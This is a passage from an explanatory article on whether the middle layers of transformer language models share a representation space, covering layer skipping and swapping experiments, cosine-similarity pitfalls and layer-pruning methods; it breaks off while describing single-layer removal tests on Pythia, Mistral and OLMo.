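# Shared representation space across the middle layers of transformers

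## How transformer layers pass on one running vector

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It is a stack of layers, from about a dozen in small models to 80 or more in large ones, which have the same internal layout but different trained weights. During training the layers always run in the same order, each on the output of the one before. Since 2024 several research groups have skipped, swapped, shuffled and repeated the middle layers of trained models (all layers except the first few and the last one or few, which are the outer layers), and the models have often kept much of their ability. Leaving out a layer near either end of the stack, or running two layers there in the wrong order, largely breaks the model.

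These results may mean that the middle layers share a representation space. Directions would then have the same meaning in all of these layers, so each could use the state left by any other. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) compares such layers to painters adding strokes to one canvas. What a layer receives and passes on determines whether this interpretation is right and what else could explain the results.

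### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one in a table. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and layers affect one another only through it.

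Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information between tokens. For a given token, it computes a score for every token in range (in a text-generating model, the token itself and the earlier ones), turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens' states. The layer computes several such averages in parallel and adds their results together. The feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. It expands the vector, typically to four times its length, applies a nonlinear function to the entries, and compresses the result back to the original length.

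Before each part comes normalization. The common version divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a trained constant. In a pre-normalization transformer, the usual design today, this happens only to the copy that the part reads, and the stream itself stays as it was. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the whole layer in equations that come down to two lines. With $h_l$ for the state that layer $l$ receives:

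$$\hat h_l = h_l + \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + \text{FeedForward}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat h_l))$$

The update of a layer is what it adds in total, its output state minus its input state: $u_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$. Chaining the equations from the first layer to the last gives

$$h_L = h_0 + u_0 + u_1 + \dots + u_{L-1}$$

where $h_0$ is the vector from the lookup table and $L$ is the number of layers. The model normalizes $h_L$ once more, multiplies it by an output matrix, and converts the result into a probability for every token that could come next.

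The order of the layers can matter even though a sum is the same in any order, because each update $u_l$ depends on $h_l$, which contains every earlier update. Removing layer 5 changes what layer 6 and every later layer add. How much it changes them is an empirical question. Normalization limits the change to some extent, because it removes the vector's length and keeps its direction. A missing update turns that direction only slightly if the update was short compared with the stream, which tends to grow longer with depth.

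Two kinds of transformer don't fit these equations. Some older ones, including BERT, normalize after each addition, so their stream is not a plain sum. Some recent ones, such as the models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), keep several parallel vectors, or streams, per token, a design known as hyper-connections. *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that each attention or feed-forward part reads one weighted mixture of the streams, typically up to four, and writes scaled copies of its output back to all of them. The mixing weights differ from layer to layer, so a finding about single-stream models does not automatically carry over.

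### Why addition could lead layers to share a space

In a plain network, every layer replaces its input instead of adding to it: $h_{l+1} = f_l(h_l)$. Reordering layer 3's output weights, and layer 4's input weights to match, shuffles the entries of the vector passed between them without changing what the network computes. The same can be done between every later pair of layers, with a different shuffle each time. So nothing in training favors a network in which entry 17 means the same thing after layer 3 and after layer 10. Sun and colleagues likewise observe that nothing in a standard multilayer network encourages a common representation.

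Addition takes most of that freedom away. The old state passes through with its entries in the same order, so a layer that wrote in its own order would add unrelated quantities together. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) analyzes this constraint in residual networks, the image classifiers that made added updates popular. Their entries can still be reordered, but only if all the layers joined by skip connections (the paths that carry the old state past a layer) reorder them in the same way. Elhage and colleagues similarly observe that rotating a transformer's residual stream leaves the model's behaviour unchanged if every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is also rotated.

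Training may add a pull of its own. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, expand the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the number that training pushes down, around the state $h_i$ at some layer:

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} u_j \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_j}$$

The approximation is good when updates are small. Each term in the sum lowers the loss if the update $u_j$ points against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training therefore encourages every layer to push the state toward a better answer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, checked this in Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers. In every layer, the update pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time. The alignment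 was far stronger than chance would produce in so many dimensions, but the cosine between the update and the gradient never exceeded 0.05 in absolute value, so nearly all of each update could serve other purposes.

A more direct test is to remove the skip connections. Li and Papyan (2024) did this in *Residual Alignment*, using image classifiers rather than transformers. They approximated each block (the counterpart of a layer) by a matrix that describes how small changes in the block's input affect its output, then compared the main directions of these matrices. The directions lined up across depth in trained residual networks, but not before training or in trained eight-block networks without skip connections.

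A direction doesn't have to keep the same meaning through every layer. A layer can read a concept from one direction and write it back in another, and later layers can adapt. Belrose and colleagues found that this happens to some degree and call it representational drift. The further apart two layers are, the more the statistics of their states differ. To read predictions from intermediate states, they had to train a separate linear translation for each layer, although a translation usually worked only slightly less well on nearby layers.

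More recent measurements suggest that the drift is larger. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained 12-layer models and found that the whole arrangement of concepts rotates from layer to layer in the first phase of the computation. A single rotation, fitted only to the token states and not to the concepts, accounted for the movement with an R² of 0.93. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares the direction of a concept before and after the run of layers in which a model assembles it. Across 493 pairs of concept and model, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.285. A stream that all layers add to makes a shared space possible, and probably likely among neighbouring layers, but whether one extends across the whole middle of a model still needs to be tested.

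### Ways of rearranging a frozen model

The tests apply five basic operations to a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed during the experiment so that the layers cannot adapt.

- To skip a layer is to leave it out, so that its input passes straight to the next layer. In symbols, $h_{l+1}$ is set equal to $h_l$.
- In a swap, two layers trade places and both still run once. Some papers say switch or interchange.
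- In a replacement, a copy of one layer takes the place of another, which then no longer runs.
- Parallel running gives several layers the same input and averages their outputs.
- A block repeat runs a contiguous group of layers a second time, straight after its first run.

Suppose a small model's running vector has three entries and starts at (1, 0, 0). Layer A adds 1 to the second entry, and layer B adds the second entry to the third. In the normal order, A runs first and produces (1, 1, 0), then B produces (1, 1, 1).

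| Operation | What runs | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, then B | (1, 1, 1) |
| Skip A | B only | (1, 0, 0) |
| Swap | B, then A | (1, 1, 0) |
| Replace B with a copy of A | A, then A | (1, 2, 0) |
| Parallel running | A and B on the same input, averaged | (1, 0.5, 0) |
| Block repeat | A, B, A, B | (1, 2, 3) |

After the swap, layer B runs while the second entry is still 0, so it adds nothing, and A writes its 1 too late for B to copy it to the third entry. Skipping A removes both A's contribution and B's, since B has nothing to copy. When the two layers run in parallel, B again reads a 0. Averaging their outputs also halves A's contribution, because the mean of the two outputs is the input plus the mean of the two updates. With ten layers in parallel, each update would shrink to a tenth.

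These experiments often use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $\frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Comparing states can give a very different result from comparing updates. In the toy model, the states before and after layer B, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0.82, but the updates of A and B, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0.

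KL divergence compares output probabilities instead of internal vectors. If the original model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the altered model gives it $q_i$, the divergence is $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i / q_i)$. It is 0 when the two agree exactly and has no upper limit. If the original model splits its probability 0.9 to 0.1 between two tokens and the altered one splits it evenly, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The order of the models affects the result, and swapping them in the formula gives about 0.51.

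### Same space, same function, any order

The toy model helps to pull apart three claims that are easy to run together.

Layers A and B share a space, in that the second entry means the same thing to both and either can run on whatever state the other leaves. Even in the table's wrong answers, only the values are wrong, and each entry keeps its meaning. A plain network can do the same job in a different code. Its first layer adds 1 to the second entry and then reverses the order of all three entries, giving (0, 1, 1). Its second layer undoes the reversal and then adds the second entry to the third, so the final state is again (1, 1, 1). If the first layer is skipped, the second layer still reorders the entries, and the result is (0, 0, 1), with the original 1 now in a place where it means something else. The same skip in the residual version gave (1, 0, 0), which is incomplete but still has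 the original 1 in the right place.

Layers A and B perform different functions. Replacing B with a second copy of A shows this, because the copy repeats A's function and cannot perform B's.

The swap shows that the order of the layers also matters. However, two layers can do different things without their order mattering. If layer B added the first entry to the third, instead of adding the second entry to the third, A and B would give (1, 1, 1) in either order. They would still do different things, and replacing B with A would still give (1, 2, 0). If two layers perform exactly the same function, swapping them changes nothing.

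So the operations don't each test a single claim. A swap can do damage even when two layers use the same space. The original A and B share one completely, and swapping them still loses the third entry. A harmless swap is also weak evidence of sharing, since the swap in the modified model is harmless because neither layer uses anything the other has written. The result also depends on what is measured at the end. If the answer depended only on the second entry, the original swap would look harmless too.

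### From image networks to language models

Before the current interest in transformers, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted and reordered parts of trained image classifiers in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They mainly studied a residual network with 54 blocks, and trained VGG, a plain network with 15 layers, for comparison. Deleting any one layer of VGG reduced it to guessing. Deleting one block of the residual network usually made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that change the size of the representation, where the effect was modest. With 10 blocks deleted, the error was still around 0.2, compared with 0.9 for guessing among the task's ten classes. They also swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks, excluding those that change the size, and the error rose smoothly as the order became more scrambled.

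Veit and colleagues explained this by counting paths. A signal can go through each block or around it, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ routes from input to output. Deleting a block removes half of these routes, whereas deleting a layer from a plain network removes its only route. They therefore saw a residual network as something like an ensemble of many shallow networks.

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, argued that this account doesn't explain how a block on one of these routes can still work when its input has changed. They proposed that consecutive blocks all estimate the same features, with the first giving a rough estimate and the later ones refining it. If $a_i^k$ is the value of feature $i$ after block $k$ and $A_i$ is the value it is heading for, the difference between the two should average zero over many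 inputs. They checked this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer residual network with four stages, each a run of blocks with the same vector size. In the first three stages, the average error was close to zero and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. The last stage, which had only three blocks, tended to underestimate.

This is close to the modern idea of a shared space and has the same limits. The claim covers blocks within a stage, not the whole network, and Greff and colleagues allowed that a network could come to depend on a particular order of refinements. Jastrzębski and colleagues also found that in some residual networks the first few blocks, especially the very first, change the representation drastically instead of refining it. Removing those blocks was catastrophic, while removing most later ones had minimal effect.

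Belrose and colleagues applied the deletion test to language models in 2023. They skipped each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn and measured how well the model still predicted ordinary text. Only the first layer was crucial. Skipping any other layer made predictions almost imperceptibly worse.

They read the robustness of residual networks to such deletions as strong support for the idea that adjacent layers encode similar representations. But a single skip could have a simpler explanation. One update out of 32 may be so small relative to the rest of the stream that the next layer receives nearly its usual input, and even a layer with its own distinct code would tolerate that. Ruling this out requires removing many layers at once, moving layers far from their usual positions, or using one layer in place of another.

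## Skipping and swapping middle layers in Llama 2 and BERT

Sun and colleagues did all three in 2024, on the same few models. They first wanted to know whether one larger layer could replace several existing ones. They suspected that the middle layers shared a representation, perhaps because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. The four researchers, from Sakana AI and Emergence AI, presented the work at the AAAI conference in 2025.

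Owen He suggested the painter analogy after seeing some of the early results. A canvas moves along an assembly line of painters. Some are better at birds and others at wheels, and each painter either adds a few strokes or passes the canvas on. They share a vocabulary for understanding paintings, so a painter can continue a canvas even if some earlier painters never received it. If the painters change places, part of the background may end up on top of the foreground, but there is still a picture. They could even all add their strokes at the same time.

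The canvas stands for the residual stream, the strokes for updates and the vocabulary for the shared representation space. The analogy therefore implies that the middle layers share a space, do different things in it, and depend on their order to some extent. Sun and colleagues offer it as a tool for thinking, not a rigorous theory. It is misleading in at least one respect. Paint hides what is under it, whereas a layer only adds its update to the stream, so reordering layers doesn't cover anything up. Reordering does damage by making some layers run before the information they use has arrived, as happens to layer B in the toy model.

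### The models and the scores

Most of the experiments use Llama 2 7B, a text-generating model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters (trained weights) and 32 layers of 202 million parameters each. For some checks, Sun and colleagues also used the 13B version, with 40 layers, and the 70B version, with 80. Their other main model is BERT-Large, which is older and much smaller, with 24 layers and 340 million parameters in total. BERT processes a whole passage at once instead of generating text, and each token can draw on the tokens after it as well as those before. It also normalizes after each addition, so a result that holds in both models applies to two rather different designs.

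The Llama 2 models took five benchmarks:

- ARC has science exam questions.
- HellaSwag tests common sense.
- WinoGrande asks what an ambiguous word, such as a pronoun, refers to.
- GSM8K consists of math word problems.
- LAMBADA asks for a word that depends on the wider context of a passage. The measure here is perplexity: a perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options.

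To put the benchmarks on one scale, Sun and colleagues normalized each score $s$ so that guessing gives 0 and the intact model gives 1:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{s - s_{\text{guess}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{guess}}}$$

Suppose the intact model gets 75% on a test with four options per question, where guessing gets 25%. An altered model that gets 50% has a normalized score of 0.5. The summary figure is the median over the benchmarks, which can hide uneven damage. With five benchmarks, the median is the third-highest score, so a model could drop to chance accuracy on two of them without lowering the median.

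Sun and colleagues tested BERT on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and summarized the results with a plain average. The standard GLUE procedure includes fine-tuning, or further training on each task, so BERT could adapt to its altered layers. This makes the results weaker evidence about what frozen layers can do, so they also ran a version in which they trained only an added output layer.

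### Skipping or swapping one layer

Swapping two neighbouring layers is a somewhat harder test than skipping one. If layers 5 and 6 of Llama 2 7B are swapped, layer 6 runs on layer 4's output, as it would if layer 5 were skipped. Layer 5 then runs on a state that already contains layer 6's update, which never happened in training.

Sun and colleagues tried skipping and swapping layers throughout the model and measured the effect on LAMBADA. The model was fairly robust to either change, except in the first and last few layers. Skipping an early layer made performance collapse. Belrose and colleagues saw a slightly different pattern in Pythia 6.9B, where only the very first layer was crucial.

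*No Free Swap* (2026) reports a similar contrast in GPT-2-Medium, an older model with 24 layers. Removing layer 5, which a swapping test had identified as safe to remove, lowered mean accuracy over six benchmarks by 1.6%, while removing layer 0 lowered it by 18.0%.

Since a single update may be too small to matter much, wider gaps make for a more demanding test.

### Skipping wider spans

To skip more layers, Sun and colleagues sent the output of layer $N$ directly to a layer about equally far from the other end of the stack, leaving out the layers in between. With $N = 13$ in Llama 2 7B, the model skips the central five layers and runs the other 27. Lowering $N$ by one skips two more layers.

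Scores on many of the benchmarks declined gradually for both Llama 2 7B and BERT-Large, with the steepest drops on ARC and GSM8K. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model can lose at least a few middle layers without catastrophic failure.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, measured more precisely how many layers models can lose before they fail. For each number of layers to remove, they chose the contiguous block whose input and output pointed in the most similar directions, which was usually fairly deep in the model rather than at its center. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question, the Llama 2 models held up well until about 45% to 55% of their layers were gone, then dropped abruptly to guessing. That would be 14 to 18 layers in the 7B version. Mistral 7B, a model with a similar design, failed at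 about 35%, Microsoft's small Phi-2 at 25% and the early Qwen models at 20%. A little fine-tuning after the removal raised these limits only slightly.

Other tests show damage much sooner. Gromov and colleagues found that removing any number of layers from Llama 2 70B lowered its scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag. In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) removed contiguous stretches of layers from Llama 2 7B and measured perplexity on ordinary text, which is 6.2 for the intact model. Not many layers could be removed before perplexity got significantly worse. So whether the decline looks gentle depends a good deal on the test. A model can still pick the right option on MMLU after its word-by-word predictions have become noticeably worse.

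The collapse doesn't have to involve the outer layers, because skipping the middle half of Llama 2 7B leaves eight layers at each end. A collapse is also weak evidence against a shared space, because missing updates can make the answer wrong even when every entry keeps its meaning, as in the toy model.

### Three groups of layers

Sun and colleagues also recorded the states inside Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and BERT-Large while running the models on the benchmarks, because skipping layers doesn't show what those states look like. For every pair of layers, they calculated the average cosine similarity between the two layers' states. This gives a square matrix with 32 rows and columns for Llama 2 7B and 40 for Llama 2 13B.

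In Llama 2, the middle of the similarity matrix is fairly uniform. Even the fourth layer from the bottom and the fourth from the top have very similar states. Similarity drops towards the ends, and Sun and colleagues count two beginning layers and two ending layers in the 7B model. In the 13B model, they distinguish layer 0, layers 1 to 3, the middle layers, and the final layer or two. They suggest from this that a model may have three separate representation spaces, for its beginning, middle and ending layers.

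Gromov and colleagues found something similar at the top of the stack. In most of the models they studied, blocks that included the last layer changed the direction of the state the most. They also removed the layers just below the last one in Llama 2 70B, so that the last layer received a state from further down. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell to near guessing much sooner than when they chose the block by similarity, which suggests that the last layer cannot use just any state from the middle.

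Sun and colleagues write that high cosine similarity *may* indicate a shared space, while low similarity is better evidence that two layers do not share one. States can point in similar directions for reasons that have little to do with what those directions mean. Sun and colleagues are more convinced by the agreement between the matrix for Llama 2 7B and the results of skipping and swapping. The layers with similar states are also the ones that the model can skip or swap with little harm. Skipping a layer tests whether the next layer can compute something useful from the state it is given, which the matrix doesn't test. When both methods give the same boundaries, the similarity is more likely to reflect meaning that the layers depend on.

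This argument is reasonable, but its two kinds of evidence, the uniform similarity matrix and the robustness to skipping layers, are less independent than they look. If the skipped layers' updates add up to a vector that is short compared with the residual stream, the states before and after those layers have a high cosine similarity, and skipping the layers is nearly harmless. Short updates would therefore produce both results, even if the next layer could not process a state very different from its usual inputs. Gromov and colleagues used the same reasoning to choose which blocks to remove.

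Sun and colleagues later found that running the middle layers in reverse or random order did less damage than skipping them. This is harder to explain in the same way, because the layers must still have contributed something useful when their inputs came from the wrong layers.

### Other sizes, other models and fine-tuning

In an appendix, Sun and colleagues repeated the skipping experiment on Llama 2 13B and 70B and compared the three sizes by the percentage of layers skipped. The trends were similar, so an 80-layer model can apparently lose more layers than a 32-layer model, but roughly the same share. Gromov and colleagues, however, found that larger, deeper models could generally lose a larger share of their layers. They removed different blocks and used a different test, which may explain the difference.

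The appendix reports how similar hidden states are across the layers of Pythia, a family of models trained on public data, with sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The hidden states come from 100 passages of LAMBADA. Even the model with 70 million parameters has clear boundaries between its beginning, middle and ending layers, and every Pythia model has just one ending layer.

The appendix is inconsistent about the beginning layers. It reports that their proportion decreases as models get larger, but then concludes that the number of beginning and middle layers grows in proportion to the total, which would keep their share the same. The Llama 2 results don't resolve this. Beginning layers make up about 6% of the 32-layer model (two layers) and 7.5% of the 40-layer model (three layers), but that difference depends on how a single layer is classified. It is safer to say only that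 the number of beginning layers stays small while the middle gets longer.

Models with similar matrices can differ in robustness. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2 7B when Sun and colleagues altered its layers, which did not surprise them because the two designs are so close. Pythia 6.9B also has a distinct middle group, but it was less robust, especially when the order of the layers changed. Both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B have 32 layers, so the number of layers can't explain the difference. Belrose and colleagues had found Pythia 6.9B very robust to skipping a single layer, which is evidently a poor guide to how a model handles larger changes.

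Finally, Sun and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning helps a model recover from skipped layers. They skipped different numbers of layers in Llama 2 7B and then fine-tuned all the remaining weights for one pass through the ARC training questions. When fewer than 30% of the layers were skipped (up to nine of the 32), the fine-tuned models lost accuracy more slowly than the frozen ones as more layers were skipped. Beyond 30%, fine-tuning made the results worse.

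The 30% limit is probably specific to this set-up. Gromov and colleagues fine-tuned their cut-down models on at least 164 million tokens of ordinary web text, which recovered most of the lost next-token prediction performance even when MMLU accuracy had collapsed. This recovery shows that the remaining layers can learn to work with the new input, but it is not evidence that they shared a space with the removed layers beforehand, so the experiments on frozen models matter more here.

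Sun and colleagues tested only models from 2023 or earlier, but the same broad pattern appears in the newer Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, found boundaries at layers 6 and 25 in both the similarity between layers and the accuracy after skipping. In *No Free Swap*, the same model kept 80.7% of its mean accuracy on four benchmarks after losing five layers. That figure does not subtract the accuracy expected from guessing, so it would be lower if normalized as in Sun and colleagues' work.

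## What high cosine similarity between layers does and does not show

Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so part of the similarity that Sun and colleagues measured between the layers of Llama 2 would appear regardless of what the directions in the stream mean. Some arithmetic shows how large that part can be.

### How the size of an update determines similarity

Let $r$ be the length of a layer's update divided by the length of the state it receives, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the two. The output state is $h_l + u_l$, so

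$$\cos(h_l, h_{l+1}) = \frac{1 + rc}{\sqrt{1 + 2rc + r^2}}$$

If a layer's update is perpendicular to the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the stream before and after the update is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, where $r$ is the update's length divided by the stream's length before the update. An update one fifth as long as the stream ($r = 0.2$) gives a similarity of 0.98.

For updates this short, the angle hardly affects the similarity, which is 0.980 if $c$ is −0.3 and 0.984 if $c$ is 0.3. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, $c$ is negative for most layers in the first half, whose updates erase some of the current state, and positive for layers in the second half. An update of any length that points exactly along the state leaves the similarity at 1.

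Claims that layers are redundant can be checked by calculating how large an update a given cosine similarity allows. *FoldGPT* (2024), a model compression method, reports a similarity above 0.9 for most intermediate layers and concludes that they play a minimal role. But a perpendicular update almost half as long as the residual stream would also give 0.9. Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, label some late layers "idle" because their similarity to the next layer exceeds 95%. A similarity of 95% allows a perpendicular update about a third as long as the stream, which could carry a good deal of information.

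High similarity between neighbouring layers is also weak evidence about layers that are far apart. Suppose 20 layers in a row each add an update with $r = 0.2$, perpendicular to the starting state and to all earlier updates. Each update lengthens the stream by a factor of $\sqrt{1.04}$ but leaves its component in the starting direction unchanged, so the cosine similarity of the first and last states is the ratio of their lengths, $1.04^{-10}$, or about 0.68.

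| Length of each update relative to the stream | Similarity of consecutive states | Similarity of first and last states after 20 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

States in neighbouring layers can have a cosine similarity of 0.98 while states eight layers apart have a similarity of about zero. This happens, for example, if each update is perpendicular to the current state and turns it about 11 degrees in the same direction within one plane.

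Real updates are not all perpendicular either. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the updates of every pair of layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, the updates of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the previous layer's update. Updates from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or somewhat aligned. If neighbouring updates in the 20-layer example had a cosine similarity of −0.2 and everything else stayed perpendicular, the first and last states would have a similarity of about 0.78 instead of 0.68.

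Average similarities measured over whole models are lower than these examples might suggest. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives each model a score based on the average similarity over all pairs of layers. The scores correspond to averages of 0.45 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.64 for Qwen3-14B. Perpendicular updates with $r = 0.2$ in all 32 layers of the Llama model would give an average of 0.81, so at least some of its real updates must be larger or repeatedly point in the same direction.

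High similarity between consecutive states doesn't require training. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) analyze a pre-normalization transformer with random weights. Normalization keeps the updates about equally long while the stream grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers. After 25 perpendicular updates of equal length, the stream is about five times as long as any one of them, so $r$ is 0.2 and the similarity is 0.98. No direction in such a network has a meaning yet. Li and Papyan compared image networks before and after training and found that the blocks' main directions lined up only after training. Unlike the similarity of consecutive states, this alignment distinguished the trained networks from the untrained ones.

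### A large component common to all states

States can also have high cosine similarity because they all contain the same large vector. Suppose every state includes (3, 0, 0), whatever the token and the layer. For one token, layer 5 stores some information in the second entry, so its state is (3, 1, 0). Layer 10 stores the same information in the third entry, so its state is (3, 0, 1). These states have a cosine similarity of 0.9 even though the two layers store the information in perpendicular directions.

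A second token, with the opposite information, has the states (3, −1, 0) at layer 5 and (3, 0, −1) at layer 10. The cosine similarity between the first token at layer 5 and the second token at layer 10 is also 0.9, so this value does not depend on what the tokens mean.

Centring, or subtracting the mean, removes the common component. The mean state at each layer is (3, 0, 0). After centring, the first token's state is (0, 1, 0) at layer 5 and (0, 0, 1) at layer 10, so their cosine similarity is 0.

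If a common component makes up a fraction $a$ of each state's length and the remainders are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between any two states is $a^2$. Measurements in *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) fit this closely. The paper compares 169 last-token states that represent demographic groups in a language model. The mean of these states is 0.95 times as long as a typical state, so the formula gives a similarity of 0.90. The measured median similarity between pairs of states at layer 17 is also 0.90.

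In other models the common component is smaller but still significant. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) sorted the states at layer 6 of a small Pythia model into clusters and compared the cluster centres. Their average similarity was 0.362 before centring and 0.002 after. A drop to about zero is almost inevitable here, because a set of vectors sums to zero once its mean is subtracted. Centring does not force the similarity between two different layers to zero, so a high value there would be informative.

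A few entries of the vectors sometimes produce most of their cosine similarity. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) compared 500,000 random pairs of tokens within each layer of BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and one other 12-layer model. In XLNet, one of the 768 entries contributed about 99% of the average similarity in layers 10 and 11. In layer 11 of BERT, similarities computed without the most influential entry explained less than 5% of the variation in the original similarities.

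Timkey and van Schijndel set single entries in the models' hidden states to zero and measured how much the output probabilities changed, using KL divergence. The entries that dominated similarity did not dominate the models' behaviour, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. If a model carries such entries from layer to layer, they will make its states look similar even when the parts that matter more for the output change direction. Subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation largely corrects for this.

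The first token of a text can also inflate cosine similarity. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) averaged the states of all tokens in short inputs to Qwen2 and Phi-3, and found a similarity of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words, including random pairs. One token near the beginning had such a long vector that it determined the average. The paper corrected for this by leaving out the first position.

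Centring has limits. *Readable, Faithful, Used* scored how faithfully the distances between states represent demographic groups. Centring raised the overall score from 0.185 to 0.301 but lowered the score within each of the three demographic types tested. Centring also discards the common component, which a layer may rely on. The similarity after centring is evidence only about whether the differences between tokens point the same way in both layers, but that is closer to what a shared representation space requires than the raw similarity is.

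### Choosing layers to remove

Much of the interest in similarity between layers comes from efforts to make models smaller and faster by removing layers that seem to do little. Two research groups proposed closely related methods for this in March 2024.

Men and colleagues calculate one minus the average cosine similarity between each layer's input and output, which they call Block Influence, and delete the layers with the lowest scores. Llama 2 7B kept 86% of its average score over 13 benchmarks after losing 27% of its parameters this way. The losses varied widely between benchmarks. MMLU fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, while the score for writing summaries fell from 19.4 to 0.7. The average also includes tests such as CMNLI, on which the intact model gets 33%, about what guessing among the three options would give. In a compressed version of the same model, removing nine layers raised perplexity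 from 8 to 41 and left MMLU unchanged.

Gromov and colleagues compared the state entering a whole block of layers with the state leaving it. Their measure is the angle between the two states, divided by 180 degrees and averaged over the last tokens of many passages. They also tried a simpler rule that ignores similarity and removes the deepest layers except the very last. After a little fine-tuning, this rule worked nearly as well as choosing layers by similarity. Knowing which layers were similar therefore added little to knowing that late layers are easier to remove.

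Similarity still commonly guides the removal of layers, according to *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a study of vision models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimDiff*, call it a widely accepted standard but show that it can be unreliable. Under Men and colleagues' method, Llama 2 7B got worse fairly steadily as it lost layers, but Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed abruptly. Chen and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is that similarity ignores the size of a change, so their method measures both similarity and size. It kept 91% of Llama 2 7B's performance with a quarter of the layers removed, compared with 88% for similarity alone.

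Yun and colleagues also choose which layers to remove by similarity, but they use the full matrix of layer pairs. They group layers with similar states and spread the removals across the groups. Removing seven of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers this way raised its average perplexity from 14 to 28, compared with 263 under Men and colleagues' method. So the matrix contains useful information, though the doubled perplexity shows that the model was noticeably damaged.

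### Small changes with large effects

In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove that a layer can leave its input almost unchanged and still be indispensable, which challenges the assumption behind all these methods. For any set of distinct inputs with correct answers, and any small number $\epsilon$, there is a transformer that answers every input correctly and has a middle layer whose input and output have a cosine similarity of $1 - \epsilon$. Every other layer has a lower similarity, yet removing that middle layer makes every answer wrong.

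Three layers and a vector with three entries are enough to show the idea of the proof. The first two entries are scores for two possible answers, and the output does not directly depend on the third. Every input starts at (0, 1, 0), which favours the wrong answer.

- Layer 1 adds 10 to the third entry, giving (0, 1, 10).
- Layer 2 adds 1 to the first entry, giving (1, 1, 10).
- Layer 3 adds ten times the first entry to itself and takes 10 away from the third, giving (11, 1, 0).

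The right answer wins by 11 to 1. Without layer 2, layer 3 has nothing to amplify, and the final state is (0, 1, 0), so the wrong answer wins. Yet layer 2 has an input-output similarity of 0.995. Layers 1 and 3 have similarities of only about 0.1, because their large changes either alter an entry that doesn't affect the answer or amplify what layer 2 wrote. Replacing 10 with a large enough number brings layer 2's similarity arbitrarily close to 1.

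The example also bears on low similarity, which Sun and colleagues regard as the better evidence that two layers do *not* share a space. Layer 1 turns the state by almost 90 degrees, but every entry means the same thing before and after. Layers can therefore share a space completely while their states point in very different directions, so low similarity doesn't settle the question any more than high similarity does.

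A constructed network proves only that such a case is possible. To see how often similar cases occur in practice, Hinostroza and colleagues removed single layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, three language models with 32 layers each, and tested them on ten datasets. For each layer, they measured the share of above-chance accuracy that the model lost without it.

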